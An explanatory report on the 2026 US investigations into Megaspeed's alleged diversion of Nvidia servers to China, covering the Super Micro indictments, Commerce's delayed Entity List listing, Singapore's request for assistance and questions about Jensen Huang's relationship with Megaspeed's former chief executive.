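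The departments also had reasons to appear united. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), an AFP report in the Express Tribune. In their joint statement, the departments credited the investigation to Commerce's "excellent work" under Lutnick and cited an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties compared with the Biden administration. A rise in penalties is weak evidence of how Commerce handled one suspect. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology in the year to May 2026, of which $347 million came from the Applied Materials and Cadence cases.

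On 3 December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) gave a third account, reporting that Commerce investigators had turned to the FBI because cases were stalling inside the department. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the report as saying that dozens of probes "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026).

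The FBI is part of the Justice Department, so agents who took a case to the FBI would in effect have been referring it to the department informally. If this happened with Megaspeed, the agents themselves may have wanted the case to leave Commerce, for reasons beyond Teter's email. But the passage that Political Wire quotes does not name Megaspeed. Agents who had arranged such a move would also probably not have seen it as a sudden halt, so the two reports may describe different cases.

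Republicans have also begun to look for the cause inside Commerce. Mollman (2026) reported in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* that Senator Tom Cotton told CBS something had gone "badly wrong" there, and that a White House official replied that Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary".

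## The criminal charges that followed

After the Justice Department took over the Megaspeed investigation, its prosecutors brought charges involving Megaspeed in a case that had begun with another company. On 19 March 2026, the US attorney's office in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California server maker. On 8 December, it unsealed a new version that added a Chinese businessman and alleged that some of the servers in the case were for Megaspeed.

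An indictment is an accusation. Prosecutors present evidence in private to a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, and the case can go ahead if at least 12 of them find probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime. The jurors do not normally hear from the defence. The defendants are presumed innocent unless prosecutors prove the charges beyond reasonable doubt at trial.

### The Super Micro case

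The U.S. Department of Justice announced the March charges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager there; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker who worked for the company as a contractor. Prosecutors accused them of selling servers with Nvidia chips through a Southeast Asian company, knowing the servers would go on to China. It was the government's highest-profile case of alleged AI chip smuggling to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Sending AI Tech to China* (2026).

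Agents arrested Liaw, a US citizen, and Sun, a Taiwanese citizen, on the day of the announcement. Chang, also a Taiwanese citizen, was a fugitive, according to MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the announcement on a Maryland state website.

Most reports put the scheme at about $2.5 billion. According to an unofficial copy of NBC News's March report, *Three men charged with illegally smuggling advanced AI chips into China*, the defendants allegedly sold $2.5 billion of servers to the Southeast Asian company, which sent $510 million worth on to China. If the copy is accurate, prosecutors had traced only about a fifth of the equipment to China by March. Reports on the December indictment describe the whole $2.5 billion as the amount the defendants schemed to divert. Both descriptions can be right, because a conspiracy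 charge covers what people agreed to do as well as what they did.

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in April, and Sun signed a plea agreement in September, Farrell (2026) reported in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*. Sun pleaded guilty in October, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). A defendant who signs a plea agreement promises to plead guilty, usually in return for fewer charges or a recommendation of a lighter sentence. Some agreements also require the defendant to help prosecutors, but neither report gives Sun's terms.

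The December charges involving Megaspeed belong to the first Super Micro case. In a second case, less than two weeks after the March indictment, prosecutors charged two Americans and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia told CRN that it had supplied no GPUs to those buyers, who had failed its checks.

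### The superseding indictment of December 2026

A superseding indictment replaces an earlier one in the same case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) lists Liaw, Chang and a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. Sun, who had already pleaded guilty, is no longer among the defendants.

Some headlines were misleading about who the defendants are. The full headline of Gooding's *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* refers to "Megaspeed Worker Indictments", but Liaw and Chang worked for Super Micro and Shao runs his own company. Liaw and Chang had also been under indictment since March, so only Shao was newly charged.

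Shao is a 52-year-old Chinese national. Prosecutors allege that his electronics company is affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military, and that he owns another company that develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

Each of the three defendants faces three counts, for conspiring to violate the export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The combined maximum is 30 years in prison, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026). The export count accounts for 20 of those years, and federal conspiracy law allows up to five for each of the others. Judges seldom impose the maximum on every count, and Shao and Chang must be caught before they can be sentenced.

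Prosecutors often choose conspiracy charges in export cases because the crime is the agreement itself, so they do not have to trace each server to Shanghai. They must still prove that the defendants knew the plan was unlawful, which could make the defendants' messages to each other more important than the shipping records.

### What prosecutors allege about Megaspeed

According to the prosecutors, Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China and hid who the orders were for. Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, said some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military.

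The allegation is that people physically moved servers to China, which is different from renting out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls it the Trump administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling. Until then, the public case against Megaspeed had rested mainly on unopened boxes, a gap between import records and inventories, and doubts about who owned the company.

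McDonald said the defendants had acted "on behalf of, among others, Megaspeed and its customers". That statement does not establish Megaspeed's share of the $2.5 billion. The Southeast Asian company in the March charges may not be Megaspeed.

The phrase "on behalf of" also leaves open who at Megaspeed knew what. Under US law, a company can be criminally responsible for what its employees and agents do in their work for it, if they act at least partly for its benefit. If Shao was Megaspeed's agent, prosecutors might be able to charge the company for his conduct. If he was instead a financier who served several buyers, prosecutors would need evidence that someone inside Megaspeed joined the plan.

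The charges concern Super Micro's servers. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought most of its restricted equipment from another manufacturer, Aivres, so a conviction would not establish where that equipment went.

### The order for more than 1,000 servers

The most specific allegation about Megaspeed concerns an order in the spring of 2025. The indictment includes a photograph of Shao and Liaw visiting a server maker's office in California around early January that year. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed as a customer from February. In April, Liaw allegedly texted Shao, "Thank you so much… for bringing big business!"

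Farrell reports that Liaw then allegedly told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a company in Japan and ship them to Megaspeed. Some of the servers contained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a licence for export to China.

According to Megaspeed's records, a server with Nvidia's older H100 or H200 chips cost about $245,000. At that price, 1,000 servers would cost $245 million, about a tenth of the alleged $2.5 billion scheme, and Blackwell servers would probably cost more. The order was therefore a substantial part of the scheme if it went through, but most of the total must have come from other sales.

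The April order is consistent with Super Micro having stopped sales to Megaspeed in February, because Megaspeed would then have needed another company to place the order. Companies on Nvidia's no-sell list may have been able to get around it in a similar way later that year.

Super Micro says "three rogue individuals" subverted its compliance process. That may be true, but the explanation is less reassuring because one of them co-founded the company.

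The text message proves little without the rest of the conversation, since anyone in sales might thank a client for a big order. Sending a server to Megaspeed in Southeast Asia in April 2025 was not necessarily illegal either. The sellers needed a licence if they knew the server would go on to China, or if Megaspeed or its parent company was headquartered there. Prosecutors will need other messages, or a witness, to prove what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers declined to comment.

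### The person called "Owner-1"

In the indictment, prosecutors refer to one Megaspeed executive only as "Owner-1". This person stepped down as managing director in November 2023 but allegedly "maintained a leadership role" and continued to work with Shao. Farrell notes that the career described matches Alice Huang's, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that she is Owner-1.

The Justice Department's policy is generally not to name uncharged people in indictments, because they have no trial at which to clear their names. The label therefore does not mean that charges have been filed or will follow.

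On paper, James Tan's shell company owns Megaspeed. If Owner-1 is Alice Huang, prosecutors seem to think she had an ownership interest that the public filings do not show, though they may have used the word "owner" loosely. The allegation about her continuing role matches the Singapore police's view of her part in the company but conflicts with the account Tim Teter reportedly gave a White House official.

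Some of the messages between Shao and Liaw refer to Alice Huang. In April 2025, when Shao was allegedly at her home, Liaw asked him for a picture of "the beautiful boss" and received a photograph that included her. If the messages are genuine, Liaw thought she was still running Megaspeed seventeen months after she had given up the title. The messages do not show that she knew about any shipment to China.

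US officials have accused Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. None of the three counts is an espionage charge. Two days before the unsealing, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that nobody should assume she is a spy, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026).

### Who has and has not been charged

Only four people have faced charges in the case. The Straits Times and Farrell reported these positions and responses on 8 December:

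| Person or company | Role | Legal position | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Co-founder of Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial | Lawyers declined to comment |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Former Super Micro sales manager | Charged, fugitive | None reported |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Former Super Micro contractor | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 | The guilty plea |
| Shuwei Shao | Owner of a Chinese electronics company | Charged, fugitive | None reported |
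| Megaspeed | Alleged recipient of servers | Not charged | Said in November that its business is "legitimate and lawful" |
| Alice Huang | Former Megaspeed executive | Not charged | Reuters could not reach her |
| Super Micro | Maker of the servers | Not charged | Blames "three rogue individuals" |
| Nvidia | Maker of the chips | Not charged | Says it is cooperating with the government |

A person or company that has not been charged may still face charges. Farrell writes that federal prosecutors are still investigating Alice Huang's alleged involvement, and Blanche has confirmed that Megaspeed is under investigation. Prosecutors might be waiting for more evidence, or might have decided that they cannot prove a case.

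The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part, as Oreskovic (2026) points out in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. But they make some of Huang's testimony to Congress the week before look worse. He had said that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. That could still be true, since he may not have seen the messages prosecutors have. He also told senators that smuggling was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at its "customer's customer's customer".

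That describes the alleged Japanese order exactly. Nvidia sold chips to Super Micro, whose servers were to go to the company in Japan, which was to supply Megaspeed. But Nvidia also knew Megaspeed as a customer that it had vetted directly in 2023 and visited several times.

### Blanche on whether Nvidia employees could face charges

Blanche gave television interviews about Nvidia on 6 December, two days before the unsealing. He probably already knew what was in the new indictment, since he was among the officials who announced it.

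The attorney general said "absolutely not" when asked whether the department had evidence of a crime by Jensen Huang or Nvidia (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said on the same programme that the department had investigations "going into" Huang's company. He attributed this to Nvidia's position and the companies it deals with. His explanation fits the usual meaning of a witness, and the department had already subpoenaed Nvidia as one.

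Blanche did not rule out charges against Nvidia employees. He said the department would charge anyone at the company it learned had committed a crime, "whether it's their CEO or someone lower", and would reassess if new information came in, according to EconoTimes' *Blanche Says Nvidia Employees Could Face Charges if New Evidence Emerges* (2026). This commits the department to very little, but it is weaker than President Trump's claim that investigators had "exonerated" Jensen Huang, since a current lack of evidence does not clear someone.

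Blanche thinks Nvidia is innocent because, he says, the smugglers deceived it. He told NBC that buyers "have to lie to Nvidia" to get servers to China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Blanche says Nvidia, Huang, broke no laws in appearances on morning news*. The export rules treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so investigators would still have to ask whether Nvidia believed the lies or deliberately avoided checking them.

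His assurance covered only "our criminal laws", which leaves open a civil penalty from BIS.

Nvidia has been more cautious. In the week before the indictment, it told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies' disclosures to investors, that its quarterly report would be late and that it was examining possible export control violations. *CBS’s Brennan Corners AG Blanche After He Disputes Nvidia Themselves Doesn’t Know* (Bahney, 2026) reports that when CBS's Margaret Brennan suggested to Blanche that Nvidia did not know whether it had broken the law, he disputed it, and she read him a quotation in reply. An examination may find no violations, but if Nvidia's was unfinished, Blanche's confidence could only reflect what prosecutors had seen so far.

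### Did the charges grow out of Commerce's file?

The December indictment shows that a case involving Megaspeed went forward after Commerce reportedly stopped its own work. It is less clear whether prosecutors built the case on what Commerce had collected.

Some evidence suggests that Commerce contributed. In the Justice Department's March 2026 release, Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, named BIS as a partner alongside the FBI, so BIS agents were involved in the Super Micro case a few months after the reported halt. According to Scribner, Blanche said in December that his department had investigated "in coordination with the Department of Commerce and the FBI" for over a year.

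Neither remark mentions the Megaspeed file. BIS has many agents, and those on the Super Micro case may not have been the ones who inspected Megaspeed in June 2025. The Manhattan office's March announcement listed only Clayton and two FBI officials, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined in announcing the December charges. Commerce may have done more of the work by then. But Lutnick also had a good reason to appear, because he was facing accusations that he had impeded such investigations, which his spokesperson denied.

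The order of events suggests that the Super Micro case was the main source. Prosecutors charged Liaw first and added Shao nearly nine months later under the same case number. Much of the new evidence consists of messages between the two. Investigators arrested Liaw in March and could have found these messages on his devices, without Commerce's Megaspeed records.

One message supports this reading. The Straits Times reports that it linked to a 2025 New York Times article about Alice Huang's ties to Jensen Huang. If that article was the investigation the New York Times published on 9 October 2025, the message came four months after the June inspection, and Commerce could not have collected it in any step the departments have described.

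Commerce's records could still have helped prosecutors understand what they found. The agents had interviewed Alice Huang and asked Nvidia for its sales records, and both the interview and the records would be useful for identifying Owner-1 and working out what Megaspeed had bought. The most likely explanation is that the Super Micro case led prosecutors to Shao and Commerce's file provided some of the background, but a list showing which agency obtained each piece of evidence could easily change that conclusion.

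### Did the transfer delay the charges?

If Commerce's halt came between 9 October and the end of 2025, as the New York Times's reporting implies, the first Super Micro charges came within about five months of it, and the charges involving Megaspeed came eleven to fourteen months after it. Blanche's "over a year" means only that the investigation had begun by early December 2025, which is consistent with a transfer in either the summer or the autumn.

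Fourteen months is not obviously slow for a case with defendants in several countries and messages that investigators may have had to translate. Sun's plea agreement in September could also be an innocent reason for the timing if he gave prosecutors information they lacked in March, but no public source confirms that he did.

Publicity is another possible explanation. Prosecutors unsealed the new indictment 29 days after the New York Times reported that Commerce had stopped its work, and a department under that kind of criticism has a reason to show progress. The date of the grand jury's vote would help to settle this, because a court can keep an indictment sealed for weeks or months. The article cannot have prompted the charges if the jurors voted before 9 November, but it might have sped them up if the vote was in December.

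Any delay may have helped Shao, who is a fugitive, avoid arrest. He was in California in early January 2025, but that was four months before Commerce's investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, and nothing suggests that anyone was ready to arrest him. Liaw's arrest in March 2026 was worldwide news and would have given Shao reason to stay away. He would probably have had that warning whichever department led the Megaspeed investigation, because it came from the decision to charge the Super Micro defendants first.

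The new indictment may also make Nvidia's August 2025 contact with Commerce an issue in court. While the case was only about Super Micro, Liaw's lawyers had little reason to ask for Teter's emails to the BIS agents. Now that the charges involve Megaspeed, they can argue that the emails are relevant to how the government investigated Megaspeed. The emails might not help Liaw much, because he allegedly sent his messages about the order in April 2025, four months before Teter wrote to the agents.

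## The trade blacklist and Singapore's request for help

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after US agents inspected the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several other agencies had wanted the listing for months. A listing can cut off a company's supply without proof of a crime, so the delay may have let Megaspeed keep receiving chips that the government could have blocked.

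### Who decides, and on what evidence

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Commerce chairs it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a company. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single agency can block a removal.

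The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal, unless every member agrees to postpone. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher committees in turn, and then to the President.

Adding a company to the trade blacklist requires much less evidence than a criminal conviction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials do not have to show that any chips reached China. Giving inspectors false information during an end-use check can be grounds for listing. A company can also be listed through no fault of its own, for instance if its host government keeps preventing checks. BIS cannot use this rule against American companies, so it could not have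 listed Megaspeed's main supplier, Aivres, which is based in California.

Once a company is on the list, anyone who wants to send it the goods named in its entry needs a licence, whether the company is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. The rule covers sales within a country as well as across borders.

| | Entity List | Criminal charge | Nvidia's no-sell list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of government departments | A grand jury, at prosecutors' request | Nvidia |
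| What it takes | Reasonable cause to believe there is a significant risk | Probable cause to charge, proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Whatever Nvidia considers enough |
| Whom it binds | Anyone dealing in goods under US export rules | The defendant | Nvidia |
| What follows | Sellers need a licence, which BIS may refuse | A possible fine or prison sentence | Nvidia stops selling |
| How it ends | A unanimous vote | A verdict, plea or dismissal | Nvidia changes its mind |

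A listing carries no fine, and the company keeps the chips it already has.

### Why list a company before charging it

A blacklisting takes effect as soon as the government publishes it, while a criminal case can take years and may never reach trial if the suspects stay abroad. If Commerce had listed Megaspeed and its subsidiary Speedmatrix by October 2025, the supplier of the 17,544 GB300 chips that Megaspeed imported in November would have needed a licence.

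Prosecutors may still want Commerce to wait, because a listing can alert suspects just as a public civil case can. Suppose investigators are reading a broker's messages and learn that 50 servers will leave a warehouse in three weeks. If they wait, they may be able to follow the servers to the real buyer, though they also risk losing track of them. If Commerce lists the broker's customer before the shipment leaves, the broker will probably cancel it, delete the messages and place the next order through a company that nobody is watching.

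This argument was fairly weak in Megaspeed's case. US agents had interviewed its chief executive in June 2025, and the New York Times revealed the investigation that October. Prosecutors may have wanted to avoid alarming other suspects, such as the Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, but agents arrested Liaw in March 2026, eight months before the listing. No public evidence shows that the Justice Department asked Commerce to hold the listing back. The reported pause concerned Commerce's investigation, whereas the committee decides on listings.

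BIS could also have imposed the same requirement through private letters to Megaspeed's suppliers. These letters require the same evidence as a listing. A supplier might have told Megaspeed why its order was late, but nothing would have appeared in public. It isn't known whether BIS sent any. Since the GB300 chips arrived, BIS seems either not to have written to whoever supplied them or to have let the delivery go ahead.

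### "Commerce has the pen"

The dispute became public on 11 November 2026, when *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the White House over Megaspeed. Two days later, Bessent told CNBC that "Treasury, War, USTR, and State" had for months favoured listing the company, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). "War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department, and USTR is the US Trade Representative. Asked about the confrontation, Bessent said only, "We don't repeat conversations in the Situation Room."

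As Bessent said, Commerce drafts the listing, but it does not decide alone. State and Defense always have a vote on the committee, the Treasury sometimes does, and the Trade Representative does not. If the Treasury had taken part, the agencies Bessent named would have had three of the five votes, enough to list Megaspeed over Commerce's objection. Otherwise, they would have had two of the four votes and needed the Energy Department's as well. If Energy had sided with Commerce, the tie would have sent the question to the next committee up. These rules were in force during the months in question, since CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, checked in August 2026, has the same text.

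Commerce, as chair, had more power over whether a vote took place. The 30 days start only when the chair circulates a proposal, and the procedure sets no deadline for circulating one. A chair who did nothing could therefore delay a listing that most members wanted, at least until another agency complained to the White House. Bessent's published remarks do not mention a formal proposal. If an agency made one, the dates Commerce received and circulated it would largely show who was responsible for the delay, but if no agency did, the others share responsibility with Commerce.

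One of the two main explanations for Commerce's reluctance is that Lutnick was wary of new restrictions in general, and that Megaspeed got no special treatment. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites reports that Lutnick had warned White House officials that export restrictions would worsen the trade war with China, and had decided against listing about 100 other companies, including the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek.

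The other explanation is that Lutnick was protecting Nvidia's sales. Axios reported that he had spent months "undoing" efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable. According to the New York Times, officials had also asked the cloud company Oracle to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to China's Tencent. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told them that Lutnick objected because canceling the deal would halt a shipment of 100,000 Nvidia chips. Lutnick's spokesperson denies that he impeded chip-smuggling investigations. Both explanations could be partly true, because a policy of avoiding new restrictions on China also helps Nvidia sell chips.

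In a letter to Lutnick, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite warnings from other agencies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). She argued that the delays, together with Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, put America's lead in technology at risk. Her letter also describes the pause as a suspension of Commerce's "administrative inquiry", which would make it narrower than the complete halt that some officials described to the New York Times. Her main points match what Bessent and the newspapers had already said, so the letter adds political pressure more than new evidence.

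On 16 November, President Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Public Trust Tracker quotes the remark in its summary of the case but does not explain what "it" was. Trump may have meant the listing, the investigation or something else. Even if he meant the listing, "might" suggests that he was guessing, so the remark does not confirm that Lutnick delayed it.

### The listing of 23 November 2026

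Commerce filed the listing ten days after Bessent's interview and hours after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The listing named seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and cited the "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that Commerce did not say any of them had diverted chips. Prosecutors first alleged diversion, involving servers for Megaspeed, two weeks later. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

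The seven include Megaspeed's main company in Singapore, its Thai company and Speedmatrix. Commerce gave "7Road International", Megaspeed's name before it split from its Chinese parent, as an alias for both the Singapore and Thai companies. It also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that was one of Megaspeed's largest customers. So the listing targeted a Chinese company's access to chips as well as Megaspeed, which bought them.

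Alibaba denied that Apex had diverted restricted chips and said it would pursue all legal avenues. It can ask the committee to remove Apex, but removal requires a unanimous vote. The export regulations allow no further appeal within Commerce.

Ten days is quick, and there is no public sign that Commerce found new evidence in that time. It probably had enough to list Megaspeed well before November but held off, either as a matter of policy or because another department had asked it to.

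By then the November chip rule already required licences for most sales of advanced chips to the three countries, so the listing made less difference than it would have a year earlier. The listing added a presumption that BIS would refuse licence applications, and it covered all goods under the export regulations, including ordinary spare parts. The replacement components that Nvidia says Commerce had let it send Megaspeed now also need a licence, which BIS will presumably refuse.

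### Singapore's investigation

Singapore was investigating Megaspeed under its own laws. Its police and customs service had started looking into several companies, including Megaspeed, by February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026), a Straits Times article, reports Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's remarks at a press conference in Canberra on 24 November 2026. He said Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use it "as a conduit" for getting around them.

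The police found no offence by Alice Huang, but they gave her a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The police finding does not clear her or Megaspeed under US law, which can make it a crime to send a server to China without a US licence even if nobody broke Singapore's rules. Because of the bar, US investigators who want to question her again are unlikely to find her in Singapore.

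In September 2025 Singapore asked the United States for help. It received only "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker, which cites a Washington Post report of 12 November 2026. Twelve days after that report, Lawrence Wong described the response more mildly: "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming."

The ministry's complaint became public as Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, began a two-day visit to Washington. The two governments discussed Megaspeed there and agreed to keep talking, Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. The closest thing to a public American reply came a few days later, when the Commerce and Justice Departments said in a joint statement that US agents had carried out the June 2025 check with Singaporean law enforcement.

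The check does not really answer the complaint, because it took place about three months before Singapore made its request, and Singapore was then helping the Americans. By September Singapore needed Washington's help because it did not know where the chips had ended up. The sales records that Commerce had requested from Nvidia could have helped Singapore's police test what Megaspeed had told them.

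The two governments also describe the check differently. Singapore's ministry said that BIS carried it out on 24 June with Alice Huang present, and that Singapore's police interviewed her separately the same day. The American statement describes something more like a joint operation. If there were two interviews, each government has its own record of her answers, and investigators could compare them.

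Washington may have had ordinary reasons for holding back. Prosecutors often want foreign requests to go through formal legal channels, which are slow, and US law restricts what they can share from a grand jury investigation. If the Justice Department had taken over by September, as the joint statement seems to imply, both obstacles could have applied. If Commerce was still in charge, the reported order not to name Megaspeed in external communications might have been an obstacle, though nobody has connected it to Singapore's request.

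Lawrence Wong said the two countries were working on a way to share information and let America "do its own enforcement". Fourteen months after Singapore's request, they were still trying to find out who had ended up using the chips Megaspeed bought.

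## The conflict-of-interest question around Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang has acknowledged a close personal relationship with Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's chief executive when US agents interviewed her in June 2025. If the relationship had begun by then, he had a personal reason to care about an Nvidia customer that two governments were investigating.

### What a conflict of interest is

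A person has a conflict of interest when they make decisions on behalf of others and have a private interest that could sway those decisions. That interest is often money, but it can also be a friendship or a romance.

A conflict of interest can exist without wrongdoing. Suppose the head of a bank is dating the owner of a building firm that borrows from the bank, and the police begin investigating the firm. The banker has a conflict even if he never discusses the loan and his staff treat the firm like any other borrower. It would be misconduct to tell the staff to overlook late payments or to warn the owner that the police are coming. Hiding the relationship can also be misconduct if the bank's rules require him to report it. The usual remedy is to tell the board and let someone else handle the loan. If he does neither, he will struggle to defend even a fair decision.

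The relationship could have affected whether Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed, how hard it looked into who was paying for the chips, and whether it approached the US government. This could have happened without Jensen Huang intending any favour, since people tend to believe those they are close to and ask them fewer questions. Under the export rules, failing to ask such questions can count against a supplier.

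Jensen Huang had a conflict for as long as the relationship overlapped with Alice Huang's interest in Megaspeed. Her departure in August 2025 would not necessarily have ended the conflict. Prosecutors refer to a Megaspeed executive, reportedly Alice Huang, as "Owner-1", and an owner can still profit from a company after leaving her job there.

### When the relationship began

Neither of them has publicly said when the relationship began or ended. Jensen Huang gave no dates in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). In it, he apologised for mistakes in his personal life and the turmoil they had caused at Nvidia.

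A photograph released on 7 June 2024 shows Jensen Huang in Taipei with a woman whom a Reuters source identified as Alice Huang, according to the caption in Scribner's *What we know about the mystery woman* (2026). Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary began receiving restricted Nvidia equipment the same month, but the photograph does not establish that the two were more than acquaintances. Unnamed sources said that President Trump learned of the relationship in October 2025, according to Public Trust Tracker, which would mean it had begun by then.

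That leaves a gap of 16 months, during which Nvidia was in contact with Commerce. If the relationship began after Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, emailed the agents in August 2025, it cannot have been the reason for the email. If it began earlier, Jensen Huang had a conflict of interest when he and two other Nvidia executives met Alice Huang to discuss Singapore's investigation of her.

He did not acknowledge the relationship publicly until November 2026. In their letter of 11 November, which the Senate Banking Committee published, senators wrote that he had done so "in recent days".

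### The suspicion that she worked for Chinese intelligence

The relationship would be a conflict of interest even if Alice Huang were not a spy, but the suspicion that she was one made it a national security matter. The New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that US officials saw Jensen Huang as the target of a Chinese intelligence operation. On 6 November it reported that China's main spy agency had recruited the woman involved. In a letter summarising the reports, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on Congress's two tax committees, wrote that intelligence officials had concluded she was passing information to the Chinese government and helping China get access to Nvidia's advanced chips (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

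The intelligence is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it is. Nobody has charged Alice Huang with espionage or any other crime, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has warned against assuming that she is a spy. China called the claims smears, according to Stanciuc. Alice Huang does not appear to have answered them publicly.

PBS News reported that Jensen Huang disputes that she was a Chinese asset, but his written testimony covers only what he believed when they were in contact: "I did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy." He added that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information. Both statements could be true even if US officials are right about her. The second concerns only whether he leaked information, and does not rule out that he favoured Megaspeed in other ways.

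He also wrote that the US government had never given him a defensive briefing about her, which is a warning to someone that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. If so, he had less reason to be suspicious. Officials sometimes withhold such a warning to protect a source or keep watching a suspect, but here that would have meant letting the head of Nvidia deal with a suspected agent without knowing it. In their 11 November letter, the senators asked whether anyone had taken defensive steps.

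Accounts also conflict over when senior officials knew. Besides the reported briefing of October 2025, Public Trust Tracker lists two later warnings, both reported by the New York Times from unnamed sources. The first was a classified memo about the relationship, overseen by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, which reached senior officials before Trump's trip to China in May 2026. The second came during a refuelling stop in Alaska, where Rubio reportedly briefed Trump in person after learning that Jensen Huang would be joining the trip. Asked in November whether he had known at the time, Trump said, "No, I didn't hear about it then." That contradicts the account of the Alaska briefing and, by implication, that of the October one.

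Wyden and Neal wrote that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly been briefed too. The Axios headline they cite states only that Lutnick "was sent" a warning, which he may not have read.

Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026. If senior officials believed in October 2025 that its former chief executive worked for Chinese intelligence, they had a strong reason to restrict its supply more than a year earlier. The reported October briefing also falls in the period when Commerce is said to have stopped its own investigation, although no public account connects the two.

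### The board's investigation and the eleven-day absence

Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation of Jensen Huang on 8 November 2026. He resigned on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Restores Jensen Huang as CEO as Investigation Continues* (2026). According to Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026), the board's chair, Harvey Jones, then said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

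Nvidia's announcement gave two reasons for Jensen Huang's return. The directors were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead, and after hearing from "senior levels of the United States government" they were confident that his return posed no national security risk. The company did not name the officials. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang said that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job. Vice President JD Vance also offered to make administration officials available to reassure the board.

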